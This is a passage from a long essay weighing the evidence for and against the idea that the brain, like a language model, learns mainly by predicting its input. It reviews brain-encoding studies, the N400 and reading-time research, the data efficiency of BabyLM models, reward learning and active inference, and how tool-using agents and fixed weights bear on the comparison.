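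To show how little these correlations prove, Antonello and Huth measured how well each set of features predicted the internal states of a program that translates English into German. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with how well the features predicted brain activity. The reasoning that favours next-word prediction would therefore also imply that the brain processes English in order to translate it into German, even though none of the five participants spoke German fluently.

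Their other argument compares the layers of GPT-2. Later layers are better at predicting the next word, so if the brain represents its own guesses, the last layer should explain something about brain activity that earlier layers don't. But in the smallest GPT-2, the ninth of the twelve layers fit brain activity best, and adding the twelfth didn't improve the fit anywhere in the cortex. This argument is weaker than the German example because GPT-2's last layer has to choose between particular pieces of words, while a brain might predict meanings and leave the exact words open. Antonello and Huth find that plausible, but they want its supporters to state it precisely enough that an experiment could disprove it.

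The middle layers also learned their features through next-word training, so their good fit to brain activity is compatible with Alexander's view that prediction builds useful concepts. The fit doesn't show that the brain built its concepts that way, because features from a translation program can also predict brain activity reasonably well.

### A good score without any language

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed Schrimpf's recordings and found a more basic problem. Schrimpf and colleagues had divided the sentences at random between fitting and testing. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity shortly before and after, so neighbouring sentences in a passage produce similar signals. If researchers fit the weights on the second and fourth sentences of a passage and test them on the third, a program can do well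 by predicting a signal close to those from the neighbouring sentences.

To find out how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that used only information about which sentences were near each other, and none about the words in them. It scored higher than GPT2-XL. It also accounted for about 82 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in one of the two passage-reading experiments, and about 63 per cent in the other. When they used each passage's sentences either all for fitting or all for testing, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed.

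Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that untrained models, with random weights, fitted brain activity surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer's design is itself brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues explained this fit with two facts about each sentence, its length and its position in the passage. An untrained GPT-2's activity happens to reflect both. For example, its activity summed over all the words in a sentence is larger for longer sentences. For the trained model, length, position and a fixed set of numbers for each word explained most of the fit. Information about word senses and sentence structure added only a little.

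Hadidi, Feghhi and Song extended this work to more models and methods in a preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, and then in *Nature Communications*. They concluded that random splitting had contributed to "influential but spurious" findings, though they noted that many studies avoid the mistake. Antonello and Huth, for instance, tested their models on stories they had not used for fitting.

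Schrimpf's view of the evidence has also changed. He co-authored *From Language to Cognition* (2025), which finds that the link between how well models predict the next word and how well they fit brain recordings fades once the models become better at language than people. It also finds that larger models don't reliably fit better when the number of features is held constant. Models in the 2021 study had reached the ceiling on one set of recordings, but the newer study uses stricter tests and finds plenty of room for improvement.

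Some resemblance survives stricter tests. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) removed information about position and tried similar networks trained on other kinds of data. It concluded that the match between models and brains depends on a model having learned human language. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) separated a model's main features from its quirks and found that the main features predict brain responses.

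This is reasonable evidence that brains and language models share some representations. But any system that handles English well has to keep track of who did what to whom, however it learned the language. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that we currently have no criterion for telling whether a model's match with brain activity reflects a shared mechanism or just a correlation.

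### Brain activity before a word begins

A more direct way to look for prediction is to check whether the brain represents a word before the person hears it. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) began by having 300 people, in six groups of 50, go through parts of a 30-minute podcast and type a guess for each next word. On average, 28 per cent of the guesses were right, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the". How predictable each word was for people correlated at 0.79 with how predictable it was for GPT-2.

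But these people had been told to guess. To find out whether listeners predict without being asked, the researchers played the podcast to nine patients with epilepsy who had electrodes on their brains for medical reasons. They fitted a separate encoding model for each moment before and after a word began. The features of a word predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before its start, when the patient was still hearing earlier words. Where GPT-2 guessed wrong, activity before the word matched the wrong guess, and activity after it matched the word the patient heard.

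*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that an encoding model may be able to estimate brain activity from before a word is heard even if the brain did not predict that word. Some of the recordings come from three people who listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. If the current word is "Holmes", the previous word was probably "Sherlock", and the brain was responding to "Sherlock" a moment ago. An encoding model can learn this association and use the word "Holmes" to estimate the earlier response.

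They tested this by replacing the brain recordings with the sound of the audiobook. A sound recording contains the words but cannot predict them. Each word's features still predicted the sound that came before it, and did so better for predictable words, as Goldstein had found with brain activity. The result was the same for the podcast Goldstein had used.

Goldstein and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They removed repeated pairs of words and subtracted from each word's features whatever it shared with the word before. The early signal survived both corrections. But Schönmann and colleagues found that the early signal in the sound recording also survives similar corrections. Removing everything "Holmes" shares with "Sherlock" still leaves numbers that identify "Holmes", so the encoding model can relearn what tends to come before it.

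The encoding model could also use the relationship between GPT-2's wrong guesses and the words before them. GPT-2 computes each guess from those preceding words, so the guess is bound to be related to them, often more closely than the surprising word that came next. The wrong guesses may therefore not be better evidence, even though the listener never heard the guessed words.

One of the paper's reviewers asked whether this distinction makes sense, since people also learn which words go together, and prediction might simply be the use of that knowledge. Schönmann and colleagues replied that representing what has been said is different from generating a guess about what comes next. They don't deny that people predict, but they suggest that brain activity before a word should count as evidence of prediction only if it can be predicted better than the sound can. In their data, it could not.

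In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) used a different test on the same Sherlock Holmes recordings and on Goldstein's podcast data. If the brain activates "monkeys" in advance, its activity before the word should resemble its activity after it. They fitted an encoding model to activity about 300 milliseconds after each word began and applied it to earlier moments. The model worked only for the last 400 milliseconds or so before the word, a much shorter period than the full early signal covers. The rest of that signal must be something other than early activation of the word.

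This still leaves those 400 milliseconds, about the length of one or two words, when a next-word guess would be most useful. Azizpour and colleagues removed the overlap by subtracting later activity from earlier activity, but they acknowledge that this would also remove genuine predictions. The brain might also represent an expected word differently from a heard one. In predictive coding, separate neurons carry predictions and errors, so the result is evidence against one form of prediction, not the whole theory.

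### Several words ahead

In 2023 Charlotte Caucheteux, Alexandre Gramfort and Jean-Rémi King reported that the brain predicts well beyond the next word. They used fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories and added features of later words to an encoding model based on GPT-2. This improved the model's fit to the recordings, most of all for words about eight places ahead, and frontal areas seemed to predict further ahead than areas that process sound. GPT-2 is trained to predict only the next word, so these results would mean that the brain predicts further ahead than GPT-2 does.

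When Azizpour and colleagues tried a similar analysis on recordings with much finer timing, later words didn't help. Adding the next word improved the fit only about 250 milliseconds after the current one began, when the listener was usually already hearing the next word. Adding earlier words improved the fit, which suggests that the brain holds on to words it has already heard.

The difference may arise because fMRI is slow. Caucheteux and colleagues had to average GPT-2's features over scans of about 1.5 seconds, long enough for several words. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that the result reflects expectations about the general meaning of what is coming, not about particular words. Someone halfway through a story about monkeys, for example, could expect to hear more about monkeys without predicting the next word.

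### What happens once the word arrives

The evidence is stronger for the moments just after a word begins. About 400 milliseconds in, unexpected words produce a larger N400, a negative voltage measured at the scalp. A review, *Linguistics and human brain*, describes surprisal as a reliable predictor of the N400 and other brain responses to language. Micha Heilbron, who also worked on the Schönmann paper, published some of the best evidence with colleagues in 2022. They used brain recordings from 19 people who listened to about an hour of Hemingway and three who listened to the Sherlock Holmes stories. GPT-2's surprisal helped explain the responses throughout, not only at the ends of highly predictable sentences. They also separated responses to unexpected grammar, sounds and meanings, and found signs that expectations about words influenced expectations about speech sounds.

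*Parallel processing in speech perception with local and global representations* found that some early brain responses to speech sounds fit a predictor that uses the whole sentence, while others fit simpler predictors that use only the last few sounds or the current word so far. The brain apparently runs these predictors in parallel. GPT-2, by contrast, has one output for each position in the text, which combines all the information the network has learned to use.

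All of this evidence is measured after the word arrives, so a skeptic can say that unexpected words are harder to fit into the sentence whether or not the listener predicted anything. A listener who hears "He spread the warm bread with socks" would have trouble fitting in "socks" even without a guess about the last word, so skeptics and believers in prediction both expect a large N400. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* endorses a compromise from Katherine DeLong and colleagues, who think comprehension probably combines predicting words with fitting them in afterwards.

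### A kite or an airplane

DeLong had already devised a way to separate the two. In 2005 she, Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas gave people sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly…", followed by either "a kite" or "an airplane". "A" and "an" mean the same thing, so neither should be harder to fit into the sentence. But "an" rules out "kite" as the next word, so it should surprise anyone who has already predicted "kite". They found that the less expected article produced a larger N400. This result became one of the most cited pieces of evidence that people predict the exact form of a word.

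In 2018 Mante Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 people. They found the usual N400 for unexpected nouns but not the effect for articles. If people do predict the forms of words this way, the effect on the brain's response is too small to detect without a very large study.

DeLong's group disagreed. In 2020 Urbach, DeLong and two colleagues pooled the original data with two later experiments from their laboratory and reported a small effect of the article's predictability, 300 to 500 milliseconds after it appeared. They described the analysis as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a successful replication planned in advance. The test also has a flaw that makes any effect harder to find. "An" does not rule out a kite, because the boy could be flying "an old kite".

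If a language model gives "a" a probability of 0.9 and "an" a probability of 0.1, their surprisals are about 0.15 and 3.3 bits. A reader who worked the same way should notice the difference. The experiments suggest that readers barely notice it, if at all, but respond strongly to an unexpected noun.

### How long readers take

People also read unexpected words more slowly. In 2024 Cory Shain and colleagues compared six sets of reading times with word probabilities from several language models. They found that reading time increases in proportion to surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. A drop in probability from 0.5 to 0.25 slows a reader as much as a drop from 0.002 to 0.001, because each adds one bit of surprisal. If reading time instead increased in proportion to the drop in probability, the first drop would slow the reader 250 times as much as the second.

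Shain and colleagues think this result counts against the idea that readers save time by preparing for likely words, which they would expect to produce a straight-line relationship between reading time and probability. They prefer an account in which readers weigh several interpretations of a sentence and adjust them as each word comes in, taking longer when a word forces a bigger adjustment. The result appears to support Alexander, since surprisal is what a language model's training reduces, but readers could make these adjustments without guessing the next word.

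For some years, language models that predicted text better also gave better estimates of reading time. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that this had reversed. Within GPT-2 and two similar families of models, the larger versions were better at predicting text but worse at predicting how long people spend on each word. Their estimates were especially poor for names. A large model is trained on so much text that it may predict a rare surname fairly well, while an ordinary reader slows down at it. Oh and Schuler suspected that large models memorize too much to predict words the way people do.

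If people read by the same mechanism as language models, we might expect better models to be better guides to how people read, but only until the models predict text as well as people do. A model that predicts text better than any person will predict words that surprise people, even if it works in the same way. Alexander could therefore say that a person is the same kind of predictor with less training and a worse memory. Another paper by Oh and Schuler that year gave him some support. They found that models fit reading times best after training on about two billion tokens, whereas GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion.

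Newer work suggests the reversal may depend on which layer of the model researchers look at. In 2025 Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues took next-word probabilities from the inner layers of large models instead of their final output. These probabilities matched human reading as well as those from small models, or better. As with the brain recordings, the middle layers matched the human data better than the last layer did.

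Misleading sentences are harder for Alexander to explain. Someone who reads "The horse raced past the barn fell" usually takes "raced" as the main verb, reaches "fell", and has to go back and work out that somebody raced the horse past the barn. In a 2024 study, Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues tested sentences with this kind of ambiguity on 2,000 people. They used ordinary sentences to estimate how much each bit of surprisal slows readers, then calculated how much the misleading ones should slow them. The real delays were far longer, and the language models also failed to predict which types of sentence would cause the most trouble.

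Less training would not obviously explain this, because the same models did well enough on ordinary sentences. A more natural explanation is that readers do something extra when an interpretation fails, such as rereading and rebuilding the sentence. This resembles the "higher level functions" that Alexander mentioned in 2019, which GPT-2 lacks.

### Do people need to predict?

In 2016 the psycholinguists Falk Huettig and Nivedita Mani argued that prediction helps people understand language but probably isn't necessary for it. Some people seem to understand language with much less prediction. In an experiment in India that Huettig had worked on, highly literate listeners looked at a picture of the right object before they heard its name. Listeners who could barely read looked at it only once they heard the name, though they had spoken the language all their lives.

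Goldstein's guessing experiment suggests the same thing. People guessed wrong for 72 per cent of the words in a podcast that most listeners would follow without trouble. This isn't decisive, because someone whose first guess is wrong may still have had useful expectations. A listener who half expected "biscuits" may understand the word more easily than one who expected nothing.

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "prediction". Azizpour and colleagues explain that some researchers use the term only when the brain activates features of a word before it arrives. Others think that if context makes a word easier to process, the person must have predicted it in some sense. By the broader definition, people predict all the time, but it would also cover a listener who merely finds some words easier to fit into a sentence than others. Such a listener is much less like GPT-2, which completes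 its prediction before the next word arrives.

### Learning a language by predicting it

Adults could be expert predictors without having learned their language by prediction. In 2012 Mani and Huettig showed two-year-olds pairs of pictures while the children heard sentences such as "The boy eats a big cake". The children who looked at the cake before hearing the word were mainly those who could already say a lot of words. This would support Alexander only if predicting had helped them build a larger vocabulary, but having a larger vocabulary may instead have let them predict.

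Language models show that a system can learn grammar and much else by predicting words, but they need far more text than any child hears. Goldstein and colleagues, among the strongest supporters of the comparison, say future studies will have to establish whether the brain uses predictive signals to learn language. They think the brain probably has other objectives as well, and that if it does rely on next-word prediction, it implements this differently from a transformer.

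The encoding studies can't settle this because they record adults who already know the language. A better experiment would change how well learners can predict while keeping the words they hear the same, then measure what they learn. Antonello and Huth say that finding a neural circuit that learns language with prediction as its objective would be strong evidence. They doubt that researchers can get convincing evidence without direct access to such circuits, which fMRI does not provide.

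## Senses, reward and action: how much the differences matter

Alexander's fourth premise is that whatever a language model lacks, compared with a person, is a matter of degree. One test is whether more of the same training would remove the difference. It did for GPT-2's muddled stories, because GPT-3 was trained the same way on a larger scale and its stories stayed coherent more often. Children learn to talk from far fewer words than a model needs, and it is less clear that more training would remove that difference. It is even less clear that more training would lead a model to want something and act to get it, since predicting text involves neither.

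### Four million years of listening

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year by one estimate, which Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) use in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* to calculate a total of 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained its 2023 model Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and Alibaba says it trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. At three quarters of a word per token, 36 trillion tokens is about 27 trillion words. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need almost four million years to hear that many.

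The comparison is a little unfair, because much of that text is about law, chemistry or programming, which no child learns by listening. A fairer question is how much text a model needs to learn what a young child knows about language. Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have tried to find out by training models on 10 million or 100 million words. The main test of grammar uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and a model scores a point if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people score close to 90.

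The overall winner among the models trained on 100 million words in 2023 scored 85 per cent, compared with 84 for Llama 2. A model can apparently learn a good deal of ordinary grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

Models do worse on harder constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "can" to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, would give "Is the dog that barking can swim?", a mistake children almost never make. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, review several attempts to train models on this sort of grammar. Models trained on nearly 10 million words of conversation with children did not reliably learn the right rule. Small GPT-2-type models did hardly better than chance at forming questions, and training them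 on 50 million words instead of 10 million made little difference. Bazin and colleagues say children have adult-like syntax by five, after hearing about 50 million words. That estimate may be too high, since Warstadt's range allows at most 35 million by that age.

The models also have advantages that children lack. They usually go through their text several times. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the organisers now allow about ten passes because they consider hundreds of repetitions of every sentence unrealistic for a child. The most successful models also learn by filling in hidden words with the text on both sides visible. One such model scored 80 per cent on the sentence pairs after training on 10 million words, while a GPT-2 model, which predicts only the next token, scored 75 per cent after training on 100 million. This is awkward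 for Alexander because, although filling in a blank is still prediction, a child listening to a sentence can't use later words to predict earlier ones.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models are "computationally distinct", partly because training a model on speech addressed to children rather than on Wikipedia makes no consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either got the same score on the sentence pairs. The argument is that if models learned as children do, they should benefit from training on what children hear. But it is unclear how much children depend on such speech, since Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it and still learn to talk. The failures with questions are better evidence of a difference.

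### Does a child have better data?

A child also sees, hears and touches things, so comparing only words may leave out most of the data. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that a small child takes in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. The optic nerves have about two million fibres. If each carries one byte per second, a child who has been awake for 16,000 hours by age four has received about 115 trillion bytes. At four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to about 144 trillion bytes. By this rough measure the two are now about equal, though most of what a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next.

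Sight can't be the main reason children learn language from fewer words than language models do. Blind children learn to speak fluently, sometimes with a modest delay, from roughly as many words as other children hear. Richer input of some kind may still help, since blind children have touch, sound and other people.

Pictures have not helped the BabyLM models either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on text and images did better than the organisers' baseline models. Gul and colleagues cite this result as one reason for closing the separate image track. But the images the organisers supplied were captioned photographs, which have little in common with standing in a kitchen while someone says the pan is hot.

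In a 2024 study, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child, along with the accompanying speech. One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance occurred together and less alike if they didn't. The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" and asked it to pick the matching frame from four. It chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

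Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated this with about 500 hours of video from three children, training separate networks for each child. On a larger set of words, the best scores were 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The parents of the child with the lowest score often talked to each other about things out of view. These results show that a fairly general learning method can connect words to objects using what a child sees and hears. But the networks learned by matching frames with speech, so the results don't show that predicting the next sense-datum is enough. Adding next-word prediction to the training made no consistent difference, though it had little chance to help because the test used one word at a time.

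Those networks went through the material many times in shuffled order, whereas a child lives through it once. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used video from one of the same children to test how much this difference matters.

| How the network received the child's experience | Correct choices (chance is 25 per cent) |
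|---|---|
| Once, in the order it happened | 27.5 per cent |
| In order, with simple replay of earlier material | 36.4 per cent |
| In order, with replay organised into events and extra training on the images | 43.4 per cent |
| Shuffled, 400 passes | 57.3 per cent |

The ordinary network learned almost nothing when it received the same sights and words in the order the child experienced them. A network that trains on one kind of material and then another tends to overwrite what it learned first, and shuffling the material prevents this. Brains may prevent it in another way, since the place cells of sleeping rats replay sequences from the day. But the memory for past images in Jiang's best system could hold the equivalent of 60 per cent of the whole video. With a fifth of that capacity, the system scored more than six points lower.

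The child had much more experience to learn from, because the full recording lasted only 221 hours. A child awake for 12 hours a day would have about 9,500 waking hours over the same 26 months, so the network received around 2 per cent of them. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) used more video, with 868 hours from 34 children and a set of 132 hours from one child. These models learn about the world from moving images, so they are closer to what Alexander describes than networks that match words with pictures.

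Richer input probably explains some of the gap, but the results from ordered video and from blind children suggest that the child is also a different kind of learner. Children may inherit part of the difference, such as a better learning method or a bias towards the right kind of grammatical rule. Alexander's premise is more plausible if it concerns only what models can do. The largest language models form questions without difficulty, so more data did remove that shortcoming, though it did not make them learn as children do.

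### Learning from juice

Brains also learn from reward. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once a light reliably came before the juice, they fired at the light instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. The neurons seemed to signal the difference between the reward the monkey received and the reward it expected.

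A simple learning rule uses that difference to correct the expectation:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

A monkey that expects 5 drops and gets 8 has a prediction error of +3. With a learning rate of 0.1, it will expect 5.3 drops next time. If it gets nothing instead of 8 drops, the error is −5 and its expectation falls to 4.5.

A reward prediction error differs from the prediction errors in Rao and Ballard's network. Those measure how an image differs from its reconstruction, and a positive error is no better or worse than a negative one. A reward error is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse, so it can also strengthen or weaken whatever the animal just did. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. In 2017 Yuji Takahashi and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in rats also responded when a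 milk reward unexpectedly changed flavour, though the rats liked both flavours about equally.

Companies now train language models in a similar way. Besides using people's ratings, they set mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. In one common method, the model answers the same question several times, and the average reward serves as the expected reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that gets two of eight answers right has an expected reward of 0.25. Each right answer then has an error of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the program makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. Next-token training, by contrast, makes a sentence more probable because somebody wrote it, even if it is foolish.

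Reward training makes today's chatbots more like people than GPT-2 was, because chatbots, like people, now combine a predictive model with learning from success and failure. But learning from rewards also makes Alexander's description of both less complete. His 2026 comparison of levels puts survival and profit in the outer process that shapes the learner, and describes the learning itself as prediction. A child who touches a nettle learns from the pain within seconds, which is too fast for evolution to be responsible. That learning is part of the inner process, and so is a chatbot's training on rewards.

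Alexander could reply that most of the knowledge still comes from prediction, and the arithmetic supports him. Marking a 1,000-token answer right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, while 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, with an average surprisal of 3 bits per token, carry 3,000 bits. Reward also seems to be a poor way to learn grammar, which children learn even though their parents rarely correct it. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes small models that researchers trained on dialogue and then on rewards. The best scored 56.4 per cent on the BabyLM sentence pairs, compared with 72.2 for the baseline, but it was already behind before the reward training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward.

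### A predictor with something to steer it

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, agrees with Alexander that the cortex learns by predicting its input, but he thinks a brain needs more than that. In his account, the cortex starts with very little knowledge and learns how the world behaves, while older structures, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain inborn circuits that make food, warmth and company rewarding. These rewards lead the cortex to prefer some outcomes to others.

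This view also helps with Alexander's old puzzle of how genes could attach desire to a concept that the brain hasn't learned yet. An inborn circuit could react to something crude, like the red dot on a gull's beak, and send out a reward. The cortex would then learn which of its concepts predict that reward, so the genes may not have to specify the neurons for the concept.

In 2020 Byrnes also doubted that a transformer could become a general intelligence just by getting bigger. He suspected that the brain understands things by searching through many small generative models for a combination that fits. For example, a listener who hears that a friend owns a "banana blanket" imagines a blanket with pictures of bananas, then perhaps one made of peel, and settles on the more sensible. Someone looking for a camouflaged animal in a photograph can search for a minute before suddenly seeing it. GPT-3,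 by contrast, had to produce a token after one pass through its 96 layers.

Byrnes's other main doubt was about new ideas. He was confident that a future GPT could learn a physics concept such as quantum capacitance from a great many texts that use it, but he doubted that it could invent the concept or learn it properly from one good explanation. A model in use can represent a new idea only in its temporary activity, and he thought it could go no more than a couple of steps beyond familiar ideas unless the new idea was stored in its weights.

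Readers pointed out that a model can use the page as a scratchpad, and that GPT-3 sometimes got a question right when the prompt made it work through the problem in writing. Byrnes replied that it might then need 30 layers at every token just to recover the thought it had written down. Reward training has since taught models to write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and they now solve problems far beyond GPT-3's ability, so the number of layers was a weaker limit than he feared. Byrnes had described his confidence as very low, and in 2023 he warned readers not to assume that he still held these views. His point that ideas a model forms while running aren't stored in its weights is still correct for most models in use.

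### Reaching for a cup

Reward explains why an animal might want a cup of water, but Friston and his colleagues think prediction can explain how it gets one. According to active inference, the part of the theory that Alexander passed over quickly in 2017, the brain moves the arm by strongly predicting the sensations the arm would produce if the hand were already at the cup, rather than by sending a list of commands. Since the hand is still on the table, the prediction is wrong. The brain could reduce the error by accepting where the hand is, or reflexes in the spinal cord could contract the muscles until the sensations match the prediction.

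Precision decides between the two. Put the hand at 0 and the cup 30 centimetres away, and give the prediction a precision of 9 and the signals from the arm a precision of 1. By the rule that Bogacz's animal used to judge its food, the brain's estimate of the hand's position is

30 + (1 ÷ 10) × (0 − 30) = 27

In this simplified version, the reflexes then move the hand to 27 centimetres. If the prediction stays at 30, the next estimate is 29.7, and the hand soon reaches the cup. If the two precisions are swapped, the first estimate is only 3 centimetres, so the brain concludes that the hand has barely moved. To start a movement, the brain therefore has to discount the evidence that the hand hasn't moved yet.

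The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, whom Alexander quoted in 2018, thought this explanation was incomplete. People who reach for a slice of pizza know that they are not eating it yet. They need to know where the pizza and their arm are, and someone who believed the pizza was already in their mouth would have trouble picking it up. Schwarz also asked where the false predictions come from, since they are so often about pleasant things.

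Later versions of the theory address the first complaint by giving the agent two sets of probabilities, one for what it believes and another for what it prefers. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes such an agent as assuming that it has achieved its goals and working out which actions would most probably have led there. Schwarz had considered a version much like this and found it more plausible but less revolutionary, because perceiving and acting would no longer reduce the same quantity.

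### Why not sit in the dark?

In 2018, Alexander raised the well-known objection that if brains act to avoid surprise, people should shut themselves in a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected can happen. He noticed that writers on free energy switched between saying that brains minimize surprise, which sounds like a reason to stay in that room, and saying that brains make their models more accurate, which sounds like a reason to explore.

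Defenders of the theory reply that what counts as surprising depends on the creature. Human beings expect to be fed, warm and in company, so a person who is hungry and alone in the dark is in a very surprising state. Friston adds that agents choose the actions they expect to lead to the least free energy. Expected free energy is lower when an action will resolve uncertainty, which on his account is why people turn on the light when they enter a dark room.

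Suppose a person expects to be fed with a probability of 0.9, so being hungry has a surprisal of 3.3 bits. Food is in one of four equally likely cupboards, and turning on the light would show which one, providing 2 bits of information. Each action's score is the surprisal of its outcome minus the information it provides, and lower is better. Leaving the light off scores 3.3. Turning it on scores 3.3 − 2 = 1.3, though the person is still hungry, and eating the food scores about 0.15. The person should therefore turn on the light and then eat.

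The reply works only because the 0.9 stays high whatever happens. If it were an ordinary forecast, someone who went hungry for a month would learn to expect hunger and stop looking for food. Something other than experience must therefore set it, which makes it much like the inborn rewards in Byrnes's account. Active inference can describe wanting as prediction, but learning to predict does not by itself determine what an animal wants.

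This problem doesn't arise during a language model's predictive training because the model can't select its training text. If it could, and were rewarded only for low surprisal, it would presumably learn to select a page that repeats one word.

### Passive models and atypical agents

Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston argued in 2024 that this passivity is what separates text models from living things. Alexander learned the theory from two of them. They accept that brains and language models both use generative models. But an animal's model has to predict what will happen if the animal pushes, bites or runs away, and the animal learns this by trying. They think this is how anything comes to have meaning for an animal, because the results affect whether it survives. On this view, a model that learns from other people's descriptions lacks this basis for meaning,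 and more descriptions would not provide it.

A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein supports part of this. They put pairs of kittens in a small carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to guide its paws by sight. The kittens from the baskets caught up within days once they could walk about freely.

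A system can also learn about action second-hand. A barometer falls before a storm, so someone who had only watched barometers and storms might wonder whether breaking the barometer would prevent the storm. A person can find out by breaking one, but a language model can also learn the answer by reading about someone who did. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed that systems trained only on records of others' experiments could run useful experiments of their own and discover causal links that were absent from their training. This makes it hard to argue that passive learning can't lead to causal knowledge, though it doesn't settle whether a system needs something at stake before that knowledge means anything to it.

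In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) replied to an earlier version of the Pezzulo paper. They describe language models as atypical active inference agents and call passivity "mostly a matter of degree". A chatbot's words affect the world because people follow its plans, other programs use its output, and some of its text ends up on web pages that a later model will learn from. The models of 2023 had no quick way to perceive these effects, since companies trained a new generation only about once a year.

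Kulveit and colleagues compare a language model's input to having no senses except for overheard conversations, which switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. Someone who heard a voice cry "Heretics must die!" would not know whether to expect a history lesson or a video game. On this view, a model invents facts partly because nothing ties it to one time and place. Its own output also returns as input, with no reliable mark of where it came from. They compare this to a psychiatric condition in which people feel that someone else controls their movements.

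"Predictive Minds: LLMs As Atypical Active Inference Agents" lists three ways to close the loop between a model's actions and its perception of their effects: later models could learn from web pages that earlier ones wrote, companies could train models on their conversations with users, or a model could update itself continuously during use. According to the paper, a tighter loop would probably make models more aware of themselves and give them a drive to change the world to fit their predictions.

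That last step needs more than a loop. If a chatbot's clichés spread across the internet and made next year's text easier to predict, next-token training would not reward the chatbot for this, because training adjusts the weights to fit the text it has, whoever influenced that text. It does not make a model more likely to produce a word today because the word will reduce its loss a year from now. The chatbot's influence on its future training data is a side effect, whereas an active inference agent reaches for the cup because it expects the movement to make its sensations match its predictions.

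### Tools, and what the model keeps

Language models now also work as agents that search the web, operate other software and spend hours on a task. An agent that changes a program can run it, read the error message and try something else, so it perceives the results of its own actions within minutes. Kulveit and colleagues counted web search and training environments in which a model's actions affect its reward as minimal versions of the missing loop between action and perception. Both are now far more developed in agents.

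Tool use weakens the claim that language models are passive. When a model deletes a file and then fails to open it, the word "delete" is connected to something the model can do. The words "heavy" and "hot" have no such connection unless someone attaches the model to a robot. Tool use also doesn't give the model a body to keep alive, so Pezzulo and colleagues can still say that nothing matters to it the way food matters to a kitten.

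But these agents learned to act mostly through reward. During training, an action becomes more probable if it leads to a program that passes its tests, whether or not the model predicted the result. This is closer to Byrnes's account of the brain than to Friston's, and it does not support Alexander's claim that prediction does the learning. More next-token training alone would not have given the models this practice at acting, so if the test is whether more of the same training would have been enough, acting was a difference in kind from GPT-2. Engineers removed much of that difference by adding reward-based training to the same type of network.

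As long as a model's weights stay fixed in use, it still differs from a brain in that it doesn't change with experience. An agent can read an error message and avoid the same mistake for the rest of the task because the message is still in its input, but its weights are unchanged when the task ends. The agent may leave notes for next time, and the company may use the record to train a later version.

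A model with fixed weights is in a position similar to Henry Molaison's. After surgeons removed much of his hippocampus in 1953, he could still think and hold a conversation, though he formed almost no new lasting memories of events. Fixed weights are therefore a poor reason to deny that a model understands what it is doing. But Molaison's brain was still learning from its errors. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day he had no memory of having tried it before. A model with fixed weights and no notes would start the third day no better at the task than it was at the start of the first.
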